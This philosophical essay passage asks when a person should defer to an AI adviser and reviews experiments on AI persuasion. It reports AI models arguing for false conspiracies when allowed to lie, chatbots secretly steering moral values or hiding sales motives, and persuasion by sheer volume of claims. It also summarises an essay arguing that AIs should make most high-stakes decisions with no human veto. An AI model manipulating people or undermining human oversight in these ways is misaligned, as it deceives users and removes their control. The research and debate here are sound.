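Simple arithmetic shows the appeal of preemption. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions of a certain kind the adviser is right 90% of the time and Mara 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the adviser will be right in six out of seven disagreements. If Mara always follows the adviser, she will be right 90% of the time. If she instead goes with her own view in a quarter of the disagreements, picked at random, that falls to 82.5%. Overruling the adviser helps her only if she can pick out cases in which it is more likely to be wrong than right.

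The arithmetic assumes that each question has a right answer and that Mara has seen enough answers to know how reliable the adviser is. This may be true for questions about her savings, but it isn't true for how to spend ten years, because she has asked that question only once.

### Risk to others and risk to oneself

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that deference can be a duty. Suppose I tend to support my country's wars and later regret it, while a friend has usually judged them better. If I rely on my own view of the next war, I expose other people to a risk of serious wrong that I could reduce by deferring to my friend. It would be self-indulgent to take that risk just to work out the answer myself. In the summary *Moral Deference*, Enoch says that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even morally required.

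This is compatible with much of what Hills says about understanding. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2019) suggests that if someone can learn a moral fact by deferring, and could not otherwise learn it without a substantial burden, perhaps she should almost always defer. It would still have been better if she had learned it without deferring. Deference can therefore be worse than understanding but much better than guessing.

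Enoch's argument does not easily apply to Mara's own life. If she chooses the wrong project, she is the main person who loses, and people are usually entitled to take risks with their own time. She may also lose little, since both projects are good. She still has a prudential reason to listen to a better judge, but she can weigh it against her wish to decide for herself. She could not reasonably ask the victims of an unjust war to suffer for the sake of her independence.

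But her choice does affect some other people. If she gets the water levels wrong, she could flood her neighbours' gardens, so Enoch's argument applies fully to the embankment. She should follow the best available advice on it, whether or not she understands that advice. Her aunts could also lose something, because there might be nobody else who offers to record their stories.

Enoch also tries to explain why deference seems odd even when it is justified. We expect a decent person to hate a war because of the people it kills. Someone who opposes it only because her friend says it is wrong cares about avoiding wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be, but does not yet feel for the victims. Similarly, in version C Mara wants whatever would be best for her, and the adviser has told her that it is the marsh. She may be choosing sensibly and still feel nothing for the marsh itself.

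### Lange on deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether people should let an AI's judgment replace their own reasons. He thinks some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities", which means that they are reliably better placed than their users in some field, whether or not they have beliefs. The case for preemption can seem even stronger for them than for human experts. They don't get tired, they may lack some human biases, and they can improve much faster. But Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption are also stronger:

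- **Uncritical deference.** An authority can overlook something that a layperson knows. If an AI is nearly always right, its users may assume that it has already considered their reasons, and they may find its mistakes harder to detect than a human expert's.
- **Entrenchment.** Someone who lets the leaders of a corrupt community think for her may never find her way out of it. AI systems can also shape what their users see and believe, and they may show none of the hesitation or incoherence that would put a user on her guard.
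- **Lost grounds.** Preemption requires people to set their own reasons aside. A human expert can usually offer other reasons in their place, but an opaque AI may return only an answer, which leaves the user with no reasons at all.

The third objection fits a program that labels X-rays better than it fits Mara's adviser, which will explain itself for as long as she likes. But the result is similar in version C, because she cannot use the explanation. The first objection applies to her directly. She may never mention her aunts' ages because she assumes such a clever adviser has already thought of them.

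Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which an AI's output is one reason among others. In practice, his rule is to defer by default but to hold back or reconsider if:

- the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it;
- the user has reasons that it plausibly did not consider.

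Suppose in version C Mara still suspects the family history would be better. If preemption is right and the adviser is a genuine authority on the question, she should set aside her suspicion and her reasons for it. If she then remembers a promise to her aunts that she never mentioned, she should tell the adviser and accept its new verdict. Under Lange's rule, she could do the same or weigh the promise against the advice herself. She could also ask a second adviser, and check whether the first recommends outdoor projects to everyone.

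She also has a more basic reason to hold back, which is that the adviser earned her trust by being right about her health and savings, and neither is much like choosing a way of life. Zagzebski could accept this point, since preemption applies only to someone with authority on the matter. So in version C, neither rule requires Mara simply to do as the adviser says. The rules would differ more if the adviser had already helped thousands of people like her to choose well. Her lingering wish to write the history would then not count under preemption, but under Lange's rule it would still count if it reflected something the adviser had missed.

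### Handing decisions to wiser AIs

Some people would go much further than Lange. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AIs should eventually make most of society's high-stakes decisions. The writer, a blogger who uses a pseudonym, thinks AIs could become more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and quick enough to deal with very rapid technological change. Before handing over most decisions, we should check that the AIs:

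- have no hidden motives of their own;
- are good at philosophy;
- will keep revising their values instead of locking them in;
- have stable preferences that change only for good reasons;
- are intelligent enough for the decisions in question;
- have done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

One could object that people should consult such AIs but keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog replies that an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make them worse. To readers who fear they would dislike the AIs' conclusions, the essay replies that you already have a reason to pursue what you would want after ideal reflection, just as you already have a reason not to drink something poisonous if you would refuse it knowing more.

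Both comparisons could be applied to Mara's choice, though the essay is not about choices like hers. The chess comparison fits poorly because Carlsen and the amateur both want to win, while Mara's veto is partly over which goal to pursue. The essay's strongest reason for overriding human preferences is that bad human decisions could harm vast numbers of other beings, including digital minds, and that reason is missing from her case. The poison comparison fits better, since Mara would be foolish to ignore good evidence that she would choose the wetland after thinking it through completely. In version C, though, her only evidence is the adviser's word.

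Nick Bostrom had stated a general principle of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be true more often than ours on most topics, so we should defer to it whenever feasible. Like Landes and colleagues, Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry in *AI and Phronesis* that people who leave their judgments to an AI will lose the ability to judge well what to do in particular situations. Aristotle called this ability phronesis, or practical wisdom, and people acquire it only by practice. Eisikovits and Feldman add that exercising it is part of living well, so losing it matters even if every one of the AI's judgments is correct.

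As a compromise, some philosophers propose heeding a superintelligence without simply deferring to it. You would first reason through the question yourself, then study the superintelligence's answer and its reasons. If you disagreed with it, you would assume that you had probably made a mistake, try to find it, and then decide. This effort is wasted if you only want the right answer, but you might also value working it out yourself, just as people sometimes walk to places they could reach faster by car.

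Heeding would suit Mara well in versions A and B. In version C she could still write down her own view before asking for the adviser's, but she could not study the grounds for the adviser's view, so she would have to defer to it or ignore it. She could keep her judgment in practice by using it on questions she does understand, such as which neighbours to put in charge of the volunteers.

### Trusting an adviser because it is clever

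These arguments help Mara only if she has good reasons to trust the adviser, and she must be able to judge those reasons herself. Hardwig admits that this is difficult. A layperson can catch only the more obvious quacks, and she usually has to ask one expert about another, a problem that Alvin Goldman has studied in detail. Hardwig also thinks that she can rationally refuse to defer if the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Such faults matter more to her than to another expert, who could test the argument itself. Mara therefore needs evidence that the adviser is competent and honest and has her interests at heart.

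People seem to treat intelligence as evidence of morality. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies in Britain, with 3,895 participants by their count. In one, participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some learned only that experts had rated the AI or the man as extremely high or very low in intelligence, and they expected the more intelligent ones to be more moral. In another study, a sudden breakthrough made the AI or the man vastly more intelligent, which raised people's opinion of the AI's morality more than of Tom's.

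Part of this inference is reasonable if a more intelligent adviser understands morality better, as it might well do. To find out whether people were inferring more than that, Myers and Everett told participants in later studies to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting good and bad outcomes, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. People expected both to rise with intelligence. They expected competence to rise more, but greater intelligence still had a large effect on the AI's perceived motivation (a standardised effect of 1.07, against 0.56 for Tom). Trust in the AI rose by about as much, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

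Greater intelligence did not reliably make AI seem less dangerous to participants, and in the final study they expected a jump in intelligence to make it both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they were not simply naive about AI. They were rating imaginary agents from short descriptions, so the studies do not show that anyone would follow such an AI's advice. Inferring an AI's good motives from its intelligence may often lead to a true conclusion at present. Myers and Everett note that more capable AI models tend to match human moral judgments better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. The inference would go wrong if a developer left that training out.

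Mara makes this inference if she trusts the adviser to choose a life for her because it is brilliant at hydrology. She also makes it, though less obviously, if she relies on its record with her savings. A good record shows the adviser is competent, but it is much weaker evidence of what the adviser would do if her interests conflicted with some other goal. Mara would learn more from occasions when the adviser had something to gain by misleading or flattering her but told her the truth.

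### Deferring and staying in charge

When someone hires a guide to take her across a glacier, she lets him choose every step, but few people would say she has stopped running her own life. She chose him, and only for this crossing. She can see whether he keeps finding safe ground, and she can turn back. If Mara's deference to the adviser met the same conditions, it could be an exercise of her autonomy.

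She has to have chosen the adviser, which takes more than not objecting to it. If it came with her phone and gradually took over more of her decisions, she would have come to defer to it without ever deciding to. If the adviser had talked her into relying on it, that would not help much unless she had some evidence of her own that relying on it was wise.

She should also set the scope of its authority. She might accept its word on water levels and its suggestions about her evenings, but decide for herself how much she owes her family. Westlund's deferential wife sets no such limits. She would move to Minneapolis or anywhere else her husband liked, and it is hard to imagine anything that would lead her to start deciding some subject for herself again.

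Checking the adviser's record is harder for a ten-year plan than for savings, because Mara will see the full result only once, at the end. But the adviser could make predictions that she can check along the way without knowing any hydrology. Before the first winter, it could tell her how high the water will stand in March, how many neighbours will still be turning up, and whether she will look forward to Saturdays on the marsh. Lange worries that experts who always defer to AI will lose the skill they need to check it. Mara would run a similar risk if she asked the adviser how she feels about the project instead of noticing for herself.

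Finally, she has to be able to back out, and this gets harder as time passes. If she has thrown out the family papers and both her aunts have died, she can still give up the wetland but can no longer write the book she had planned. She could keep that option open by spending a few weeks recording her aunts before she starts on the wetland. Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests that if society hands decisions to AIs early, there should ideally be a legal way for people to take them back.

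Under these conditions, the decision to rely on the adviser is clearly Mara's own. The plan is also hers, in the sense that she chose it and can answer for choosing it this way. The parts she left to the adviser determine what she can approve of in the plan itself.

### Facts and ends

Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there can be evidence, such as the claim that a marsh will recover in ten years. It is less clear that there can be evidence for "Being outdoors should matter more to me than remembering my grandmother."

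Deference can be acceptable on questions about how one ought to behave or think, as well as on questions of fact. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* gives etiquette and logic as examples. Someone who asks which fork to use has usually already decided to be polite, and a better judge can tell her how to do so without changing that goal.

It is harder to explain why deference about ends should be a problem. Fileva, in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, accepts a moderate suspicion of moral testimony but argues that the main explanations for it all fail, including the one that appeals to autonomy. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* appeals instead to the way people learn to judge. It accepts letting an AI explain to a child why the ocean is salty. But if the child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, it argues that a parent should struggle to answer,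 because the attempt develops moral judgment in both of them. This is a good reason not to defer about everything, though it hardly shows that someone Mara's age must work out every such question alone.

Raz's later work suggests a more direct reason. He added to the normal justification thesis the condition that an authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing whom to marry does not seem to be one of them. A matchmaker with an excellent record might choose better than you would, but most people would rather choose for themselves and accept the risk.

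Mara can defer to the adviser on what the marsh will do. She can also let it work out which project would give her more of what she cares about, provided she has told it what that is and corrects it when it gets her wrong. But the adviser might say she ought to care less about her family's past and more about being useful. If she simply took its word for this, it would be choosing her goals as well as helping her pursue them. Raz could reply that some reasons apply to people whether or not they care about them, and that a wise adviser might know these reasons better than Mara does. Even so, it seems more important for Mara to decide for herself how to weigh her family against her town in her own life than to get the answer exactly right.

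On Zagzebski's second test, a view is worth adopting from an authority if it will survive one's own later reflection. Mara could still use the adviser's ranking as a prediction that she will come to share it, and spend a season on the marsh to see whether she does. If she still thinks mostly about her grandmother's letters in spring, the prediction was wrong, however good the adviser's record.

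## Do the reasons do the persuading? Evidence from experiments with AI

The four positions assume different things about what happens when Mara changes her mind. The Kantian argument assumes that she weighs the adviser's reasons. Price suspected that listeners often defer instead, and defenders of deference hope that anyone who defers has good evidence that the adviser is reliable. Experiments on AI persuasion have raised another possibility, that the sheer number of facts overwhelms her.

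These explanations predict different results. If people weigh reasons, a good argument should move them more than a bad one or none at all, and it should be easier to convince them of truths than of falsehoods. If they trust the source, it should matter who they think is speaking, and leaving out the reasons should make little difference. If they are swayed by the number of claims, an adviser who makes more of them should be more persuasive, whether or not the claims are true.

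### Moral advice with and without reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three studies to test whether an AI's reasons convince people or people just defer to it. Participants judged moral dilemmas, received advice, and could then revise their judgments.

- In the first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them equally well.
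- In the second, participants talked to a real language model. Neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they thought it was affected how much it persuaded them.
- In the third, the model defended its recommendation with good reasons, with patently absurd reasons or with none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did. Absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

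If people had been weighing the reasons, good ones should have helped, and they didn't. But the results are also awkward for defenders of deference such as Hardwig and Zagzebski. On their accounts, a rational person defers because she has evidence that the adviser is reliable, and here the adviser's record made no difference. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one answer at a time, whenever the advice seems good enough. People may reject a recommendation when the reason given for it is absurd, but an excellent reason doesn't make them more likely to accept one that already sounds fine.

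*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a graver question, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some participants saw ChatGPT's advice with an argument and others without one, and it influenced both groups.

However, someone who follows advice that comes without reasons may not be deferring. Suppose you are wondering whether to tell a friend that her business plan is hopeless, and an adviser says only "Tell her." You already know most of the arguments on both sides, so the advice may just prompt you to look at the matter again, as Rahij made Sonja look at the rain by pointing to the window. This could happen in many everyday dilemmas, but not with the hydrology in version C, because Mara has no reasons of her own about water tables for the advice to bring to mind.

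### The number of claims

What the adviser says matters a great deal on questions of policy, where most people know few of the facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies. The most successful, supplying facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible.

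The methods Marshall finds most troubling did worse. Deep canvassing, his example, which involves exchanging personal stories, was less effective than the bare instruction. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. By contrast, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

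The models made more mistakes when they used more facts. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was accurate in 78% of its claims under the other strategies, but only 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. The false claims do not seem to explain why it was persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

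*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three of its four experiments, an AI or a human argued by text for one of ten British policies. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed participants' agreement with the policies, compared with an AI chat about a neutral topic.

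| Persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

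Restricting the AI to shorter, slower replies made a much clearer difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell too, but only about half as much.

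Volume therefore seems to explain most of AI's lead over people. It explains less of AI's total persuasive power, because the slowed AI still did as well as the coached debaters, keeping roughly 70% of its effect.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

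Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why the number of claims matters, and their data cannot decide between them:

- each claim may add a little to the case;
- a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to this listener;
- listeners may take a long list as a sign that the case is strong.

If either of the first two is right, listeners are still responding to reasons. Mara might hear thirty facts about the wetland, forget most of them and change her mind because nobody else nearby can give the project ten years. She would still meet Mitchell and Douglas's condition that the listener recognise at least some of the reasons. If the third is right, she is relying on the length of the list, which is poor evidence when the adviser could have produced thirty facts for almost anything.

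In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI told them what donations achieve. On average, it raised 14.7 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. So AI persuasion can change what people do, at least when little is at stake.

### Arguing for true and false conclusions

A better test of whether people weigh reasons is to have an AI argue for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false.

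In the first study, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to lie. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant. Participants thought the arguments for the theory were better on average and more often contained information they had not heard before. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards, was about as persuasive as this version in both directions.

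In the third study, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the conspiracy theory, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for it. This increase was smaller than before partly because the AI sometimes set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only about 64% as persuasive as before.

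Requiring accuracy therefore gave the truth an advantage that listeners' own judgment had not given it. The AI could still mislead some people with mostly true statements, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Daphne did the same to Charles when she convinced him that a closed shop was open. A rule that every statement must be true would protect Mara from invented studies about marshes, but she still would not know what the adviser had left out.

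Two other findings suggest that the quality of the arguments did matter. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The average effects were similar, but large changes of mind were more common in the direction of the truth. The researchers also told participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them, and had an AI rebut the false claims in another conversation. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In a later study, corrections did not undo the effect of arguing against conspiracies.

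On Koralus's view, this is roughly how we could tell a well-founded judgment from a shaky one, since a well-founded one survives further questions. But the participants may have been deferring all along, first to an AI that argued for the conspiracy and then to one that corrected it. They had also just learned that the first AI had deceived them, which gives even someone who cannot follow the rebuttal a good reason to drop the belief.

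### What people think they are talking to

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion by text, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and so they were persuaded more.

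Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, traced this to a belief that there is no point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, people said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance. Arguing back is one of the main ways people test what they hear, so participants who thought the AI could not change its mind may have examined its case less carefully. Galley thought that respect required persuaders to be open to the listener's reasons. Tomaino's results suggest that a persuader who merely seems closed can also weaken the listener's thinking. Mara's adviser might get better objections from her by telling her about real cases in which users changed its recommendation.

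People may also trust an AI's motives more than a person's. According to Stanford University (2025), Tormala and Lu found that people are more receptive to opposing messages when they hear that an AI wrote them, because they think AI is better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The last of these beliefs is wrong when someone has instructed the AI to persuade.

But the label does not always matter. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, people followed human and AI advice equally. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o argued against people's dubious beliefs. It introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert", and it reduced belief in both groups. The label may matter more when there is little evidence to discuss, as with the question of when to exercise, than when the AI has many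 facts to offer.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered experiment in the United Kingdom, found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it is trying to persuade them. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, we could treat the persuasion that remains after disclosure as the part that respects the listener, and be suspicious of the rest. This is only a rough guide, because a warning can also lead people to unfairly dismiss good arguments.

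A chatbot may remain persuasive even when people know it is trying to sell them something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. When shoppers knew this in advance and the products carried a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose one, only slightly fewer than without the warning. The share fell to 40.7% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intention, perhaps because it had to leave out its best arguments to seem neutral.

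Hidden steering can still work, though. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot acted as a neutral ethics coach and discussed with users how wrong some action was. It was secretly instructed to raise low ratings of wrongness and lower high ones. To raise a low rating, it was supposed to bring up neglected harms and duties through questions and comparisons, without judging the user. This is very close to the steering by questions that Koralus has to guard against.

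### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most of these experiments paid people to have a single conversation that an AI used to change their minds, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. To see how well this carries over to ordinary use, Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups:

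- the first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them;
- the second used an ordinary chatbot;
- the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have the kind of conversation that changes attitudes.

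This fits what others have noticed outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no real-world sign of the persuasive power that AI shows in experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

None of this should reassure Mara much. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom mention economic policy, so the effect may be small only because the chatbot had few chances to argue. Mara asked her adviser how to spend ten years, and they have talked about it for weeks. She has already given the adviser the attention that a political campaign would struggle to get, and her situation is much closer to the open conversation than to the hidden persuasion.

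### Reasons that nobody had time to weigh

These results could be taken as good news. Stafford calls AI's persuasiveness a good thing in the subtitle of *Language models are persuasive*, and cites an election experiment in which the models' most common methods were politeness and the use of evidence. It is better for an AI to persuade people with facts than with threats or flattery. Simon similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

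But people who can inspect a reason do not always do so. The conversations in the debating experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. If those with the unrestricted AI took about as long, it made one of its 37 claims every 23 seconds, and in that time the participant also had to read the rest of the message and write a reply. Nobody could check more than a few of the claims. If they were true and relevant, they were reasons in Mitchell and Douglas's sense, and participants may well have changed their minds because of them. But participants had not weighed most of them by asking whether each was true, how much it mattered and what could be said against it.

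Volume and trust are therefore less separate than they first appeared. A claim you cannot check will move you only if you believe it, and people in these conversations mostly had to take the AI's word. Pooling their four studies, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent AI users moved less. A participant who heard 37 claims could defer to the AI on each one and may still have felt that she was following an argument, as Mara does in version B.

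Mara could still have weighed the claims in a weaker sense. If she accepts on trust that the marsh will recover in ten years, she can decide for herself how much that matters. Someone who wants to leave the town better than she found it will give the recovery more weight than someone who mainly wants to be outdoors. The experiments can't show how often people do this, because they measured how much people's views changed but not how people reached their new views.

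The AI's effect faded no faster than that of the human persuaders, which suggests that participants did more than give in to the volume of its messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Psychologists have found that when people change their minds without thinking carefully, the change tends not to last. The AI's long, rapid messages gave participants less chance to argue back, so we might have expected their effect to fade faster.

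Taken together, the experiments give the least support to the view that people carefully weigh each reason. On moral dilemmas, people seem to accept advice that sounds plausible, with or without an argument. On questions of policy and fact, they respond to claims that appear to support a conclusion, but they take most of these claims on trust and rarely notice false ones. They do use some judgment, since absurd reasons can put them off, corrections can change their minds back, and the largest changes of mind are more often towards the truth.

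Version B therefore looks like the normal case. Mara could move closer to version A by asking the adviser for no more than three reasons at a time and checking them before the next conversation. Slowing the AI reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points, and she might reasonably think she is better off without that influence. But she would still have to ask someone else to learn about the reasons the adviser leaves out.

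### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether anyone endorsed a goal. A participant can move ten points on a question about housing policy and never think about it again. Mara has changed her plans for ten years of her life, and the results may not carry over to that kind of change. People might resist more when an adviser questions their plans for their own lives, or they might resist less because no opposing party is arguing the other side.

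A few of the measurements come closer than a rating of agreement does. Shoppers could swap their product for cash, and those the chatbot had persuaded valued their products at least as much as those who had chosen without its persuasion. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory made people much less willing to share posts that supported it. Arguments for the theory raised private belief by 16 to 23 points with three of the four AI models, but they raised willingness to share a supporting post by at most about 9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

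Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. In Westlund's terms, these participants may have accepted a conclusion they were not ready to answer for. If so, an experiment that measures only belief will overstate how much of the change people would answer for.

An experiment on endorsement would have to vary the quality of the argument separately from its source. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* studies both, but it measures trust rather than endorsement. To measure endorsement, one could recruit people who have a free day each week and have not decided how to use it. They would rank several worthwhile local projects, and an adviser would then argue for one they had ranked in the middle.

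One group of participants would hear a sound argument that includes the main objection. A second group would hear an argument of the same length, with the same number of true claims, that leaves the objection out. A third would get only a recommendation. Half of each group would believe the advice came from an AI with an excellent record, and the other half would believe it came from another participant. Everyone would then start on the project they chose.

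Six weeks later, an interviewer who did not know which advice they had received would talk to them, without the adviser or any notes. The questions would be much like the ones Inge asked Mara:

- Why this project, and what is the best case for the one you ranked first?
- Would it suit a friend whose circumstances are different?
- How would you answer this objection, which the adviser never mentioned?
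- Do you want to be someone who keeps doing this, and what would make you stop?

The researchers would also record how many days each person actually spent on the project. Finally, they would tell everyone how the adviser had chosen its argument and what it had left out, and let them change projects. In the shopping experiment, shoppers could similarly reconsider after learning which products were sponsored.

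If people weigh reasons, those who heard the sound argument should be more likely to keep their project and better able to defend it, whoever they thought the adviser was. If they mostly trust the source, the AI's record should matter more than the argument, and many should struggle to answer the new objection. To test the effect of volume, a further group would need to hear the same argument with three times as many facts.

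We would also need a group whose projects came from a lottery, because after six weeks almost anyone might be able to explain why clearing ditches is worthwhile. If the lottery group could defend their projects as well as everyone else, a good defence would be weak evidence that the adviser's reasons had persuaded anyone.

The most informative group would be the people who never heard the main objection, because they are in Mara's position in version B. Suppose they were as committed and fluent as the people who heard the sound argument, but many changed projects as soon as they learned what the adviser had left out. Their commitment and fluency would then have been poor evidence that the choice was fully their own. If most considered the objection and kept their projects, the missing information would have mattered less than critics of version B suppose.

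An experiment like this could not ethically try to talk people out of plans that matter deeply to them, so it would have to use modest goals. Six weeks is also a short time to test a commitment. It would be worth interviewing everyone again after a year, since about six-sevenths of the AI's effect in the debating experiments had disappeared within about ten months.

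## Can a weaker judge check a stronger arguer?

If version B is the normal case, it matters how close Mara can bring it to version A without becoming a hydrologist. She cannot check the adviser's whole argument, but people often judge contests they could not win. She might look for signs that the adviser deserves to be believed, ask a second adviser to attack its case, or try out the life it recommends.

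### A novice with two experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can reasonably believe one of two experts who contradict each other. Suppose a second AI adviser tells Mara that the marsh will not recover and that she should write the family history. Many of the advisers' statements will be what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that she cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Others, such as the claim that she is happiest outdoors, will be *exoteric*, meaning that she can.

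An argument gives a listener *direct* justification when she has good grounds to believe its premises and to think they support its conclusion. This is hard to get from esoteric premises, especially when another expert disputes them. Goldman thinks a listener can also get *indirect* justification from how the experts argue. If the first adviser answers every point the second one makes, while the second leaves several points unanswered, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. Mara could infer this without knowing whether any of the answers is correct.

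Goldman calls this kind of evidence delicate. A quick, smooth reply may show that an expert has already thought about an objection, but it may only show that someone coached her well. This evidence is even weaker with AI, because a system that writes 300 words in under a second answers every objection quickly and smoothly.

Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, describes a case in which arguments give a layperson almost no help. She wants a healthier diet and finds two camps online, one recommending a lot of fat and the other a lot of carbohydrate. They disagree about which blood marker best indicates health, and both can cite scientific studies. She cannot weigh the studies, so something minor, such as which camp she hears first, determines which one she believes. By Mitchell and Douglas's definition, that camp has rationally persuaded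 her.

Mara could test for this by having two friends hear the cases for the wetland and the history in opposite orders. If each friend preferred the project she heard about first, they would not have learned much from the arguments.

### Whom to believe

Besides the experts' arguments, Goldman lists four kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- whether other experts agree;
- how people who can assess expertise rate each expert, including through formal credentials;
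- whether either expert has an interest or bias;
- how often each has been right before.

Agreement is worth less than it seems. Suppose one adviser believes a claim and another agrees. Goldman shows that the agreement adds evidence only if

P(second agrees | first believes it and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it and it is false).

A guru's followers fail this condition, because they agree with him whether he is right or wrong. A second copy of Mara's adviser would probably fail it too, and a different AI might do little better if it had learned from the same sources. An ecologist would be much more useful if she agreed with the adviser 90% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, because her agreement would double the odds that it was right.

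An arguer's interests are often easier to discover than their errors. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A patient could find out who had funded a report even without being able to follow it.

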